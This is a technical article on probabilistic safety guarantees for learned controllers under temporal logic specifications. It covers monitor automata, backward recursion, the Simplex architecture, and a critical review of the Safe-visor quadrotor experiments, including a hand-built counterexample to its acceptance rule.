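# Probabilistic safety guarantees for learned controllers under temporal safety specifications

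## Safety requirements over time, stated as probabilities

A probabilistic safety guarantee for a learned controller is a proven lower limit on the probability that the machine it steers obeys a safety rule throughout a run. A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from control laws written by an engineer. The safety rule, called a temporal safety specification, applies to a whole sequence of outputs, and any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. Designers settle for a probability because wind and sensor noise are random, and in many systems no controller can rule out a violation. The methods come from control engineering and from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

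### From a sentence to an automaton

In *Towards Safe AI* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a quadrotor must follow a ground vehicle and stay within 0.5 m of it along the east–west axis for one minute. The controller acts ten times a second, so the requirement covers 600 steps. The number of steps over which a specification must hold is its horizon, H.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at a single step. The drone's rule needs only one, *near*, which is true when the gap is at most 0.5 m. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has operators that refer to time. X ψ is true at a step if ψ is true at the next step. F ψ is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and G ψ is true if ψ is true now and at every later step. ψ₁ U ψ₂ ("until") is true if ψ₂ is true now or at some later step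 and ψ₁ is true at every step before then. The drone's rule is G *near*, or G≤600 *near* with the horizon included.

Along the north–south axis, Zhong and colleagues add a condition to the general limit of 0.5 m. If the drone comes within 0.3 m, it must be within 0.4 m one step later and within 0.45 m two steps later. The formula that applies both requirements at every step is G(*near* ∧ (*within 0.3* → (X *within 0.4* ∧ XX *within 0.45*))). A gap of 0.43 m is now a violation if the drone was within 0.3 m one step earlier and is allowed otherwise, so whether an output is acceptable depends on its history.

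"Safety" has a narrow technical meaning here. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite executions. It is a safety property if every execution outside the set has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to any execution in the set. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to an execution in the set. "The drone eventually lands" is a liveness property, since the drone may still land after any number of hours in the air. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "stay near until you land" splits into "never leave before landing" and "land at some point".

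This definition covers any rule whose violation can be observed and cannot be undone, whether or not the violation is harmful. It leaves out any harm that the designer did not write into the rule. Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. For example, "the drone lands within 600 steps" is a safety requirement because, if the drone has not landed by step 600, the violation can be observed at that step. A fixed horizon therefore excludes fewer requirements than it might seem to.

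*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines a bad prefix as a finite word that no infinite continuation can turn into a word of the language. Every finite extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix, and a bad prefix is minimal if none of its shorter beginnings is bad. For G *near*, the bad prefixes are the finite sequences that contain at least one step beyond 0.5 m, and the minimal ones end at the first such step.

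A monitor automaton is a deterministic finite automaton that detects bad prefixes as they happen. It has a finite set of states, including a start state and some marked states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state from the current state and the latest reading. The east–west rule needs two states, *intact* and *broken*, of which *broken* is marked. The automaton stays in *intact* while readings are within 0.5 m and moves permanently to *broken* at the first reading beyond that. The north–south rule needs a few more states because the automaton must record whether the drone was in the inner band one or two steps ago. In both cases, the automaton replaces a condition on the whole history with the condition that the current state is never marked.

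Kupferman and Vardi show that this conversion can produce a very large automaton: one that recognises every bad prefix of an LTL formula may be doubly exponential in the formula's length. They also offer a smaller automaton that detects at least one bad prefix of every violating run, though perhaps not the earliest. In their example, G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)), no step can satisfy both q and ¬q, so a single step without p already guarantees a violation, but recognising this requires noticing the contradiction. Late detection hardly matters when checking a design on paper, but it could matter a good deal for a component that must intervene in flight. The drone's two rules are so small, however, that the exact automaton takes negligible computation.

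### The model and the required probability

The automaton tracks the rule, and a separate model supplies the probabilities. The simplest such model is a Markov chain, which Kwiatkowska and Parker define in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* as a set of states, an initial state and a matrix whose entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. The probability of a finite path is the product of the entries along it. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probability distribution over next states. A policy is a way of choosing actions, and an MDP with a fixed policy behaves like a Markov chain. A trained network that maps states to actions is one such policy.

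The safety requirement for a specification φ over H steps then reads

P(the run of length H satisfies φ) ≥ η.

The left side is the satisfaction probability, and η is the required probability, the lowest value the designer accepts. Zhong and colleagues set η = 0.99, which is equivalent to a failure threshold of ν = 1 − η = 0.01. The satisfaction probability is a property of a model, while the satisfaction rate is the share of observed runs that met the specification. The two agree only as far as the model resembles the world.

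Zhong and colleagues assign a probability distribution to the noise but not to the vehicle's acceleration. They treat the vehicle as an opponent that sees the drone's command before choosing its acceleration within fixed limits, and their bound must hold whatever it chooses. This makes the model a stochastic game. The designer does not have to guess how the vehicle's driver behaves, but must prepare for a driver more hostile than any real one.

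Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is the standard notation for these requirements. It puts a temporal formula inside an operator P with a probability bound. In the syntax of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, the drone's requirement is P>=0.99 [ G<=600 near ]. A state satisfies this formula if a run starting there stays near for 600 steps with probability at least 0.99. Because the bounded formula is true or false of each state, it can be nested inside another. In a Markov chain, P>=0.99 [ G<=600 P>=0.9 [ F<=20 home ] ] means that, with probability at least 0.99, the drone stays for 600 steps in states from which it would get home within 20 steps with probability at least 0.9.

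According to PRISM's *The P operator*, a probability bound on an MDP must hold under all policies. The drone can't meet such a bound, because one of the available policies flies straight off. A designer who can choose the policy can instead use the query Pmax=?, which returns the highest probability that any policy achieves, while Pmin=? returns the lowest. The maximum shows whether a requirement is attainable. If the best policy reaches 0.97, no safety mechanism can reach 0.99 in that model. PRISM can also output a policy that attains the maximum. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of applications, describes a clear shift in robotics from checking finished systems toward generating controllers in this way. It cites a planner for autonomous underwater vehicles whose policies outperformed hand-designed ones in a real-world trial.

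### Safe per step, safe per run

A safety probability can refer to a single step or to a whole run, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose each step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others. A run of 600 steps is then safe throughout with probability 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55, so the controller breaks its rule in about 45% of runs. For a 600-step run to be safe with probability at least 0.99, each step can fail with probability at most 1 − 0.99^(1/600), or about 1.7 in 100,000.

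Reliability engineers use a continuous version of the same calculation. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on work by the computer scientist Lui Sha, give the probability of no failure during a mission of length t as R(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. With λ = 0.001 per step and t = 600, this is again about 0.55. The guarantee weakens quickly as the mission gets longer. Under the same independence assumption, a drone that is safe for one minute with probability 0.99 is safe for an hour with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55.

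Steps in a real run are seldom independent. A drone that is 0.6 m away now will probably still be too far away a tenth of a second later. If violations come in long stretches, a few runs contain most of them. Suppose 99.9% of all outputs across many runs of 600 steps are within the limit. If the violations fill entire runs, 99.9% of the runs are clean. If each failing run contains exactly one violation, the average of 0.6 violations per run means that only 40% of the runs are clean. The share of clean runs can lie anywhere between these extremes, so the share of safe outputs does not determine it.

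Even when the steps are not independent, the chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the chances at the individual steps. If every step's chance is at most 0.01/600, again about 1.7 in 100,000, then the whole run is safe with probability at least 0.99. This bound often overestimates the chance of a violation. The backward recursion avoids the overestimate by following the dependence from state to state.

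### The best achievable satisfaction probability

To compute a satisfaction probability, one runs the model and the monitor automaton side by side. Each state of this product is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the MDP and q is a state of the automaton. *Incremental Temporal Logic Synthesis of Control Policies for Robots* (2012) gives the transition rule. Under action a, the product moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the MDP's probability P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise. L(s′) is the label of s′, the set of atomic propositions true there. Because the automaton is deterministic, adding it does not change the probability of any run. The satisfaction probability in the original model therefore equals one minus the probability that the product ever reaches a marked state. *RECREG* (2026), a method for safe reinforcement learning, restates this textbook theorem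 for fixed policies.

Let Vₙ(s, q) be the highest probability of staying out of the marked states for n more steps, starting from (s, q). The recursion starts at the end of the run and works backwards:

- V₀(s, q) = 1 if q is unmarked.
- Vₙ(s, q) = 0 if q is marked, for every n.
- Otherwise Vₙ₊₁(s, q) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vₙ(s′, δ(q, L(s′))), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

When no steps are left, a rule that has not been broken can no longer be broken. With n + 1 steps left, one tries each action, averages the values of the states it may lead to, and keeps the highest average. The value at the starting state for n = H is the Pmax of the requirement, and the maximising actions form a policy that attains it. To evaluate a given controller, one replaces the maximum with the action that the controller would choose. Zhong and colleagues apply the same recursion to the probability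 of failure, so the drone minimises and the hostile vehicle maximises.

A toy drone with three states illustrates the recursion. It is at the *centre*, at the *edge* of the permitted zone, or *outside*, and it must never be outside. From the centre it stays at the centre with probability 0.9 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.1, whichever action it takes. At the edge it has two actions. A gentle correction returns it to the centre with probability 0.5, leaves it at the edge with probability 0.46 and lets it drift outside with probability 0.04. A sharp correction returns it to the centre with probability 0.95 and overshoots to the outside with probability 0.05. From outside it always flies back to the centre, but by then the automaton is in *broken* and the value is 0. The product records that the drone has been outside, which its position alone would not show.

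| Steps left | Value at centre | Value at edge | Best action at edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none needed |
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | gentle |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.95 | sharp |
| 3 | 0.9914 | 0.9462 | sharp |
| 4 | 0.9869 | 0.9418 | sharp |

With one step left, the gentle correction is safer, at 0.96 against 0.95 for the sharp one. With two steps left, the gentle correction's value falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.46 × 0.96 = 0.9416, because the drone may still be at the edge and run the risk again. The sharp correction is now better, at 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. A rule that considered only the next step would therefore choose the wrong correction at every step except the last. From the centre, a required probability of 0.99 is attainable over three steps (0.9914) but not over four (0.9869). Over 600 steps, the best policy achieves about 6%, although no single action has more than a 5% chance of failing.

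The calculation is exact, and it visits every product state at every step, so its running time grows with the number of states. *Safe Mission Planning under Dynamical Uncertainties* (2020) uses a recursion of this form to maximise the chance that a robot completes a mission in a changing environment. In that problem, the number of environment states grows exponentially with the size of the map. If each of 100 map cells is either hazardous or safe, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Continuous systems such as a real drone have infinitely many states, so the recursion needs a finite abstraction, which is a finite model that approximates the continuous one with a stated error.

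### Why designers put a layer around the controller

For a small model, one can insert the trained network into the recursion as the policy and read off the result. For a large network that acts on continuous inputs, this requires proving what the network outputs over whole regions of states, which is hard. Zhong and colleagues point out that the verification problem for neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential effort in the worst case. The exact tools they review typically handle a few layers with a few hundred neurons each. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* that verification also needs the network's parameters, which a supplier may not hand over. The controller is then a black box, whose outputs others can observe but whose inner workings they cannot analyse.

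Another approach is to train for safety by subtracting reward whenever the controller breaks the rule. A penalty alone guarantees nothing, because training can increase total reward by allowing some violations. Suppose a run that breaks the rule loses 100 points, and flying close to the limit earns 2 extra points per run. A policy that flies close and breaks the rule in 1.5% of runs then averages half a point more than one that stays clear of the limit and never breaks it. Successful training will select the first policy, even if the designer wanted violations in at most 1% of runs. A heavier penalty lowers the violation rate at which the two policies break even, but it does not certify the trained network's actual rate. Zhong and colleagues cite methods that encode the specification in the reward and derive a probabilistic guarantee from it, but they object that these methods apply only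 where a suitable reward is easy to design, which is not the case for some control tasks.

A safety layer avoids both difficulties. It is a component outside the controller that checks the controller's outputs and can replace them. A shield, for example, uses a model of the environment to block or replace unsafe actions. Corsi and colleagues observe that designing such a layer usually takes less work than verifying the whole system, because the model needs to contain only what affects safety. A model for collision avoidance can leave out the drone's camera settings and delivery schedule. The proof also covers every sequence of outputs the controller might produce, so engineers can retrain the network or switch to another supplier's without a new proof, provided that the machine and its surroundings still match the model.

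Retraining can change how often the layer has to step in. A layer that rejects every output is perfectly safe but makes the learned controller pointless. A probability of safety is therefore weak evidence of a layer's usefulness unless it is reported with an acceptance rate, the share of the controller's outputs that the layer lets through.

### The Simplex architecture

The arrangement predates the neural networks it is now used with. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, developed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could replace control software in plants that were already running. In one of their anecdotes, a factory left a proven process improvement unused, partly because the last change to the control code had halted the process. The usual remedy for faults, several identical computers that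 vote, doesn't solve this problem, because the old majority outvotes even a good upgrade if engineers install it on only a minority of the computers, while a bug in an upgrade installed on the majority determines the result of the vote.

Simplex gives the software versions unequal roles. New, unproven software controls the plant while a trusted safety unit stands by, ready to take over when the plant approaches the boundary of its permitted states. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright. They invited audience members to insert arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran, and report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

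In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting example. There are two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program can rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or alter items. A single pass checks that its result is in order, and a timer enforces a deadline. If the fast program misses the deadline or fails the check, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore correct for any fast program, and Sha includes the case where a human does the sorting.

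Control is harder than sorting because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. But one can check where the command leads. If the trusted controller could still recover from the resulting state, the command is safe to execute. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should stay within the range of conditions that its secondary controller can stabilise. The secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years.

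In the later literature, the unproven part is called the advanced controller and the trusted part the baseline controller, and a decision module switches between them. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, explain that the decision module cannot simply check whether the next state is permitted, because physical systems have inertia. Suppose a drone must stay within 0.5 m of the vehicle. It is 0.28 m away, moving outward at 1 m/s relative to the vehicle, and can brake at 2.5 m/s², so it needs 0.2 m to stop. If it brakes now, it halts at 0.48 m. If it coasts for one 0.1 s step, it reaches 0.38 m, which is still within the limit, but it can no longer stop before 0.5 m. A check of the next state alone would have approved the coasting command.

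The original design requires a baseline controller already proved safe. There is a standard way to construct one for systems with linear dynamics and linear limits, but Mehmood and colleagues note that there is no direct method for nonlinear systems. Their variant checks safety at run time instead. At each step, the baseline controller proposes a short plan that begins with the advanced controller's command. The decision module accepts the plan only if it can show that the plan keeps the system safe indefinitely under every disturbance in the model. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan it accepted. By induction, a system that starts with a safe plan stays safe whatever either controller outputs, because the module only ever replaces one safe plan with another. A second theorem shows that the module never overrules the advanced controller if every command from that controller leaves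 a safe plan available, the baseline controller always finds such a plan, and the module accepts every safe plan.

In the traditional Simplex design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets control return to the neural controller and retrains it during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still bases its runtime protection on Simplex, with a learned controller that proposes actions and a verified one that takes over when the monitored state requires it.

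Simplex in this form gives an absolute guarantee against disturbances of limited size, but random noise often has no such limit. Zhong and colleagues model the noise on their drone as Gaussian, so an arbitrarily large gust has a small but positive probability, and no plan is safe under every disturbance. Their design therefore keeps the supervisor and fallback controller but changes the test for using the learned controller. At each step, the supervisor accepts the learned controller's output only if the estimated probability that the whole run satisfies the specification remains at least η. Otherwise, it uses a safety advisor, a controller that supplies the output with the highest probability of satisfying the specification.

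All of these designs rely on a model and a fallback instead of trusting the learned controller. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider the need for an accurate model a great burden, because conventional control theory also requires one. That seems too relaxed for guarantees over long runs, where small modelling errors compound. A model that overlooks a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure per step predicts that every 600-step run will be free of failures, when only about 55% will be. If designers compute the fallback from the same model, as they do with the safety advisor, it offers no independent protection against such an error. The Boeing 777's fallback was trusted because of decades of flight, whereas a safety advisor is only as reliable as the transition probabilities used to compute it.

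## A quadrotor with a safety advisor

The main test of the Safe-visor architecture, named for its safety advisor and supervisor, is a drone that must stay within 0.5 m of a ground vehicle. Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo presented the design at a conference in 2019 and then in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), for rules that keep a system inside a fixed set. "Sandboxing" is a computer security term for running untrusted software where it can't damage the rest of the machine. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) extended the design to rules that need a monitor automaton and accounted for the error of the finite model. Zhong, Cao and colleagues added an adversarial vehicle and flew a real drone in *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic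 Games* (2022), and Zhong and colleagues published a revised version in 2023. Zhong's *Safe-sec-visor Architecture for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a later extension that handles safety and security properties together.

The supervisor is meant to guarantee that a whole run satisfies the specification with probability at least η, whatever the network outputs and however the vehicle drives. But the guarantee fails in a hand test of the supervisor's acceptance rule on a model with a few states. The measured results are therefore stronger evidence here than the theorem.

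### The drone and the vehicle as players

A stochastic game is a Markov decision process with a second player. In each state both players choose an input, and the two inputs together determine the probability distribution over next states. The drone game has a separate copy for each axis. Let p be the gap between drone and vehicle in metres, v their relative velocity, u the drone's acceleration and w the vehicle's. One step of 0.1 s then changes the state as follows:

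- p′ = p + 0.1v + 0.005(u − w) + 0.004ξ₁
- v′ = v + 0.1(u − w) + 0.045ξ₂

The drone's input u can take any value between −2.5 and 2.5 m/s², and the vehicle's input w any value between −0.6 and 0.6 m/s². ξ₁ and ξ₂ are independent standard Gaussian random variables. In a typical step, noise shifts the gap by about 4 mm and the relative velocity by about 4.5 cm/s. Zhong and colleagues obtained these noise magnitudes from trials on their own equipment.

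The drone can accelerate four times as hard as the vehicle, so it has a chance against an opponent that sees each command before moving. Each axis has its own safety layer with a required safety probability of 0.99. The two failure probabilities add up to at most 0.02, which gives a guarantee of 0.98 for both axes together.

The game also assumes that the layer has access to the exact state at every step. In the laboratory, motion-capture cameras supplied the drone's position and velocity, so the experiment did not test imperfect sensing.

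### A finite copy of the drone

To build the finite abstraction, Zhong and colleagues divide the region with gaps up to 0.5 m and relative velocities up to 0.4 m/s into cells of 0.02 m by 0.02 m/s. This gives 50 × 40 = 2,000 cells, and one state for everything outside the region brings the total to 2,001 states. They also reduce the drone's accelerations to 25 values and the vehicle's to 12. A matrix of about 1.2 billion numbers then holds the probability of each transition between states under each pair of inputs.

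A guarantee for this grid is worth little unless the real drone stays close to it. The link is an (ε, δ)-approximate probabilistic relation, a set of pairs (x, x̂) in which x is a state of the real system and x̂ a state of the finite model. It must meet three conditions:

- In every pair, the outputs of the two systems differ by at most ε.
- For every pair and every input û to the finite model, the real system has an input u that keeps the two together. Whatever the vehicle then does, the next pair is again in the relation with probability at least 1 − δ.
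- Every initial state of the real system has a partner in the finite model.

ε limits how far the drone can be from its copy, and δ limits the chance per step that the copy stops tracking it. Even a small δ greatly weakens the guarantee over a long run. With δ = 0.01, the guaranteed probability of tracking for all 600 steps would be 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

For the drone, Zhong and colleagues achieve δ = 0 and ε = 0.0674 m. They do it by letting the same noise act on both systems. When one subtracts the copy's motion from the drone's, the noise cancels, and what remains is the rounding to the grid plus a difference of at most 0.05 m/s² between the vehicle's real acceleration and the nearest of its 12 values. Both have fixed limits. A feedback term keeps the remaining difference from growing:

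u = û − 16.66(p − p̂) − 4.83(v − v̂).

If the drone is 1 cm further out than its copy and moves at the same speed, it accelerates by an extra 0.17 m/s² in the opposite direction. After each step, the software updates the copy using the drone's measured state and the vehicle's acceleration during that step. The software therefore needs the vehicle's acceleration only after the step, not in advance.

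With the published matrices, the corrections use up to about 1.29 m/s² of the drone's available 2.5 m/s² of acceleration, which leaves about 1.2 m/s² for û. Zhong and colleagues give the limit on û as 0.12, presumably with a misplaced decimal point, since a copy restricted to 0.12 m/s² could not counter a vehicle that accelerates at 0.6 m/s².

### Computing the advisor

The advisor comes from the backward recursion of the previous section, written for the probability of failure. Let Vₙ(x̂, q) be the lowest failure probability that the drone can secure over n more steps, when its copy is at x̂ and the monitor automaton is in state q. V is 1 whenever q is a marked state, and V₀ is 0 for every other q. For unmarked q,

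Vₙ₊₁(x̂, q) = min over û, max over ŵ of [ (1 − δ) · Σ T̂(x̂′ | x̂, û, ŵ) · Vₙ(x̂′, q′) + δ ],

where T̂ is the transition matrix and the sum runs over all next states x̂′. As before, the drone minimises and the vehicle maximises. The added δ treats every loss of track as a failure.

The choice of q′ accounts for ε. The automaton's state depends on the real gap, but the recursion tracks only the copy's position, which may differ from the real gap by up to 6.74 cm. The recursion therefore uses the least favourable automaton state that some gap within that distance could produce. For the east–west rule, the copy must stay within 0.5 − 0.0674 = 0.4326 m, or the calculation counts the run as a failure. The north–south rule imposes tighter limits for two steps after the drone has come within 0.3 m. If the copy is at 0.29 m, the real gap could be anything from about 0.22 to 0.36 m, so the drone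 may or may not have triggered those limits. The recursion uses whichever case has the higher failure probability.

Zhong and colleagues report about 1.2 hours of computation for the east–west advisor and 5.2 hours for the north–south one. Most of the difference is because the north–south automaton has four unmarked states and the east–west automaton has one. The calculations for different states are independent, so a parallel program could be much faster, but theirs did not run them in parallel. All of this computation happens before the flight. In the air, the advisor looks up û in a table and adds the feedback term.

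The table also contains the advisor's own failure bound, V₆₀₀ at the start, which must be at most 0.01 for the requirement of 0.99 to be achievable.

### The supervisor's two checks

The network receives the positions and velocities of the drone and the vehicle and outputs a target position and velocity. A fixed linear controller converts this target into an acceleration. The supervisor evaluates only the acceleration, so it requires no information about the network.

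The supervisor first checks whether the relation would still hold at the next step if the drone executed the proposed acceleration. It searches for an input û that would keep the copy within the relation, and immediately rejects the proposal if there is none. For the drone, this reduces to evaluating one inequality for each candidate û. When the drone and its copy coincide, the proposed acceleration may differ from û by up to about 1.76 m/s². Since û can be as large as 1.2 m/s², every acceleration the drone can produce passes in that case. The check can reject proposals only when the drone and its copy have drifted apart.

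If a suitable û exists, the supervisor estimates the probability that the whole run will satisfy the specification. At step k, it accepts the proposal if

C₁(k) · C₂(k) ≥ η.

C₁ covers the steps already taken. For each one, the supervisor computes the probability, as it stood just before the step, that the step would not break the rule if the vehicle made the worst possible move. C₁(k) is the product of these probabilities, so it includes the risk of those steps even though the drone survived them.

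C₂ is the probability, again assuming the worst vehicle, that no violation occurs from step k + 1 to step H if the drone executes the proposed acceleration now and the advisor flies from then on. It is right to assume that the advisor flies later because accepting a proposal commits the drone for only one step. Each factor also contains the term 1 − δ to account for the chance of losing track, and this term equals 1 for the drone. If several values of û fit the proposal, the supervisor uses the one with the lowest estimate.

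Suppose C₁ has fallen to 0.996. A proposal with C₂ = 0.995 gives 0.991, and the supervisor accepts it. A proposal with C₂ = 0.992 gives 0.988, and the supervisor replaces it with the advisor's acceleration.

C₁ never increases, because each new factor is at most 1. Once it drops below η, the supervisor must reject every later proposal, however harmless. The advisor's steps lower C₁ too, so a difficult stretch that the advisor handles well can still lock the network out for the rest of the flight.

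An exact calculation of the satisfaction probability would not need such a record of past risks, but the supervisor lacks the information for it. Zhong and colleagues explain in the 2021 paper that the supervisor observes only one history, which does not show what the network would have proposed in states the run missed or what it will propose later. Their "history-based supervisor" uses only this history and takes little computation. At each step, C₁ needs one more factor, and C₂ needs a weighted sum over numbers already in the advisor's table. On the drone's ground computer, the layer took 3 to 4 milliseconds on average, out of the 100 available per step.

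### Results in simulation and in flight

Zhong and colleagues first tested the layer in 2022, running 100,000 simulations in which the controller chose accelerations at random and the vehicle also moved at random. In their 2022 paper, they also reported flying a physical drone with a trained network. For the 2023 paper, they ran 10,000 simulations with different noise, using a trained network and a vehicle that drove a clover-shaped path. All tests used H = 600 and η = 0.99.

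| Test | Axis | Satisfaction rate with layer | Satisfaction rate without layer | Controller inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, random controller | East–west | 100% | 0% | 70.51% |
| Simulation, random controller | North–south | 100% | 0% | 70.03% |
| Simulation, network | East–west | 100% | 100% | 92.75% |
| Simulation, network | North–south | 100% | 100% | 92.40% |
| Physical drone, network | East–west | 100% | 0% | 2.50% |
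| Physical drone, network | North–south | 100% | 0% | 8.00% |

The random controller gives the clearest evidence that the layer works in the model. It broke both rules in every run without the layer and in none with it, although the layer let through 70% of its inputs. Random accelerations mostly cancel out over a second or so, which may be why so many individual inputs are harmless.

The network kept to both rules in all 10,000 runs without the layer's help, so the layer prevented no violations by rejecting between 7% and 8% of inputs. Zhong and colleagues attribute these rejections to the robust design, since the supervisor allows for a hostile vehicle and the simulated one followed a fixed path. They chose a fixed path because a worst-case strategy for the vehicle is hard to construct. The simulations therefore confirm that the drone copes with noise, but only the proof supports the claim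 about an adversarial driver.

The physical drone behaved quite differently, and when the network controlled it alone, the gap grew beyond 0.5 m. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the training simulation and the real machine caused this. They had trained the network by reinforcement learning against vehicles on random paths, leaving out noise and disturbances because training had trouble converging with them. With the layer, the drone satisfied both specifications, but the supervisor accepted only 2.5% of the network's inputs on one axis and 8% on the other.

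So the advisor did almost all of the flying, issuing 39 of every 40 commands on the east–west axis. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the network can still be employed under the layer, but this is true only in a literal sense. The flight shows that an advisor computed from a grid of 2,001 states can keep a real drone near a moving vehicle, but it provides little evidence about how to get useful work out of a network that is unsafe on its own. The task also makes the advisor look better than it might elsewhere, because staying within half a metre of the vehicle is nearly the same as following it. On a task where staying safe contributes less to the goal, such as inspecting a bridge, an advisor in control 97.5% of the time would achieve very little.

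Neither version of the paper breaks the rejections down by cause. The network may have proposed dangerous accelerations at most steps, which would call for a better network. Or C₁ may have fallen below 0.99 early in the flight and caused the network's later proposals to be rejected, which would call for a better acceptance rule. A plot of C₁ over time would show which happened.

Neither version gives the number of physical flights. The acceptance rates suggest a single flight, since 2.5% of 600 steps is exactly 15 and 8% is exactly 48, but several flights could produce the same percentages. The 2022 version lists the same acceptance rates and computing times for the physical drone as the 2023 version, but it has "N.A." for satisfaction where the 2023 version has 100% and 0%. The matching rates and times suggest that the later figures describe the same flight data.

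The 2023 paper is also ambiguous about what its percentages count. It defines them as the share of "outputs" that satisfy the specification, but the 0% figure makes sense only if "outputs" means whole output sequences, as it does in the 2021 paper. If each step counted separately, the share couldn't be 0%, because the drone started with a gap of zero and so at least its first output was within the limit. If there was one flight with the layer and one without, 100% and 0% stand for one success and one failure. A single successful flight would be nearly as likely with a satisfaction probability of 0.9 as with 0.99, so the physical test can't confirm the required probability.

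### Heaters, traffic lights, cars and a motor

Zhong and colleagues had already tested the same rule, without the opponent, on four simulated systems. They also simulated each system with the advisor alone, which shows how much using the other controller reduces safety. The table makes this comparison for three of the four systems.

| System | Required probability | Satisfaction rate with layer | Advisor alone | Without layer | Inputs accepted |
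|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room heater | 0.99 | 99.02% | 99.18% | 0% | 19.12% |
| Traffic light | 0.9995 | 99.958% | 99.989% | 0% | 8.51% |
| Electric motor | 0.999 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 84.73% |

In the original paper, Zhong and colleagues simulated the heater and the traffic light a million times each. The heater had to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C for 40 steps of nine minutes. The room started at 19.01 °C and the untrusted controller left the heater off, so every run failed without the layer. The traffic light had to keep the density of cars on a stretch of road below 20 for 8,186 steps, or more than 13 hours, while the untrusted controller switched between red and green at every step.

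These controllers are deliberately bad and contain no learning, but their tests are more informative than the drone's in one respect, because some runs failed and the failure rate can be compared with the requirement. In the heater test, the advisor alone exceeded the required safety rate by 0.18 percentage points. The supervisor gave up 0.16 points of that margin by letting the other controller act, which is close to the most it could have given up. The drone's 100% success rate shows that it met the requirement, but not how much of the caution was unnecessary.

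A network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the motor, which comes from the 2021 paper by Zhong and colleagues. The specification covered 21,000 steps, or seven minutes at 50 steps a second. The current had to stay between 0 and 2.4, and the speed between 1.5π and 2.5π radians per second. Once the speed had entered a narrow band around 2π, it had to remain between 1.75π and 2.25π. Partway through, the network received a target speed of 1.78π, just above the lower limit. It broke the specification in all 100,000 runs without the layer and in none with it, and the supervisor still accepted about 85% of the network's inputs. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to the original promise, because the layer prevented every violation while leaving most of the control to the network.

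The remaining system in that paper was a pair of cars. The rear car had to bring the distance between them into the range from 0 to 3 within eight steps and hold it there for three more, without ever letting it leave the range from 0 to 10. A controller that accelerated at random did this in 55.87% of runs. Zhong and colleagues report that with the layer, which accepted 27.27% of the inputs, the runs met the required probability of 0.9.

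The cars also show the method's limits. Their state consists of the distance and two velocities, so a grid with 100 cells along each dimension has a million states, and its transition matrix would fill about 149,000 gigabytes. Zhong and colleagues replaced the model with a one-dimensional approximation, which needed 101 states and about 1.6 megabytes but gave a looser relation, with ε ≈ 0.8 and δ = 0.01. That is tolerable for a task of about a dozen steps but would be far too loose for the drone's 600. The drone fits on a grid only because its two axes separate into two-dimensional problems.

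Finer grids improve accuracy and add little computing time during operation. For the motor, going from 10 × 10 to 60 × 60 cells reduced ε from 0.50 to 0.08 and lowered the advisor's bound on the failure probability, while the supervisor's average computing time rose from 0.24 to 0.50 milliseconds. Most of the added computation happens beforehand, since the number of entries in the matrix grows with the square of the number of states.

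### Testing the acceptance rule by hand

According to the central theorem of the 2023 paper, a supervisor that applies the rule at every step ensures a satisfaction probability of at least η. A two-step model is enough to test this. Let η = 0.5. From the start, the run moves to state A or state B with equal probability, whatever the input. Neither state violates the safety specification, but every input at B leads to a violation at the next step. At A, a careful input never leads to a violation, and a risky one does half the time.

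The advisor chooses the careful input at A. It succeeds in every run that passes through A and in none that passes through B, so its satisfaction probability is 0.5, which exactly meets the requirement.

Suppose the controller proposes the risky input whenever it reaches A. At the start, C₁ is 1 because no step has been taken, and C₂ is 0.5, the advisor's probability. Their product equals η = 0.5, so the supervisor accepts. If the run reaches A, C₁ is still 1 because the step from the start could not break the rule, and C₂ is 0.5 because the risky input fails half the time. The product again equals η, so the supervisor accepts the risky input. At B, C₂ is 0 and the supervisor rejects the proposal, but the advisor's input also fails. The whole run succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, half of what the theorem guarantees.

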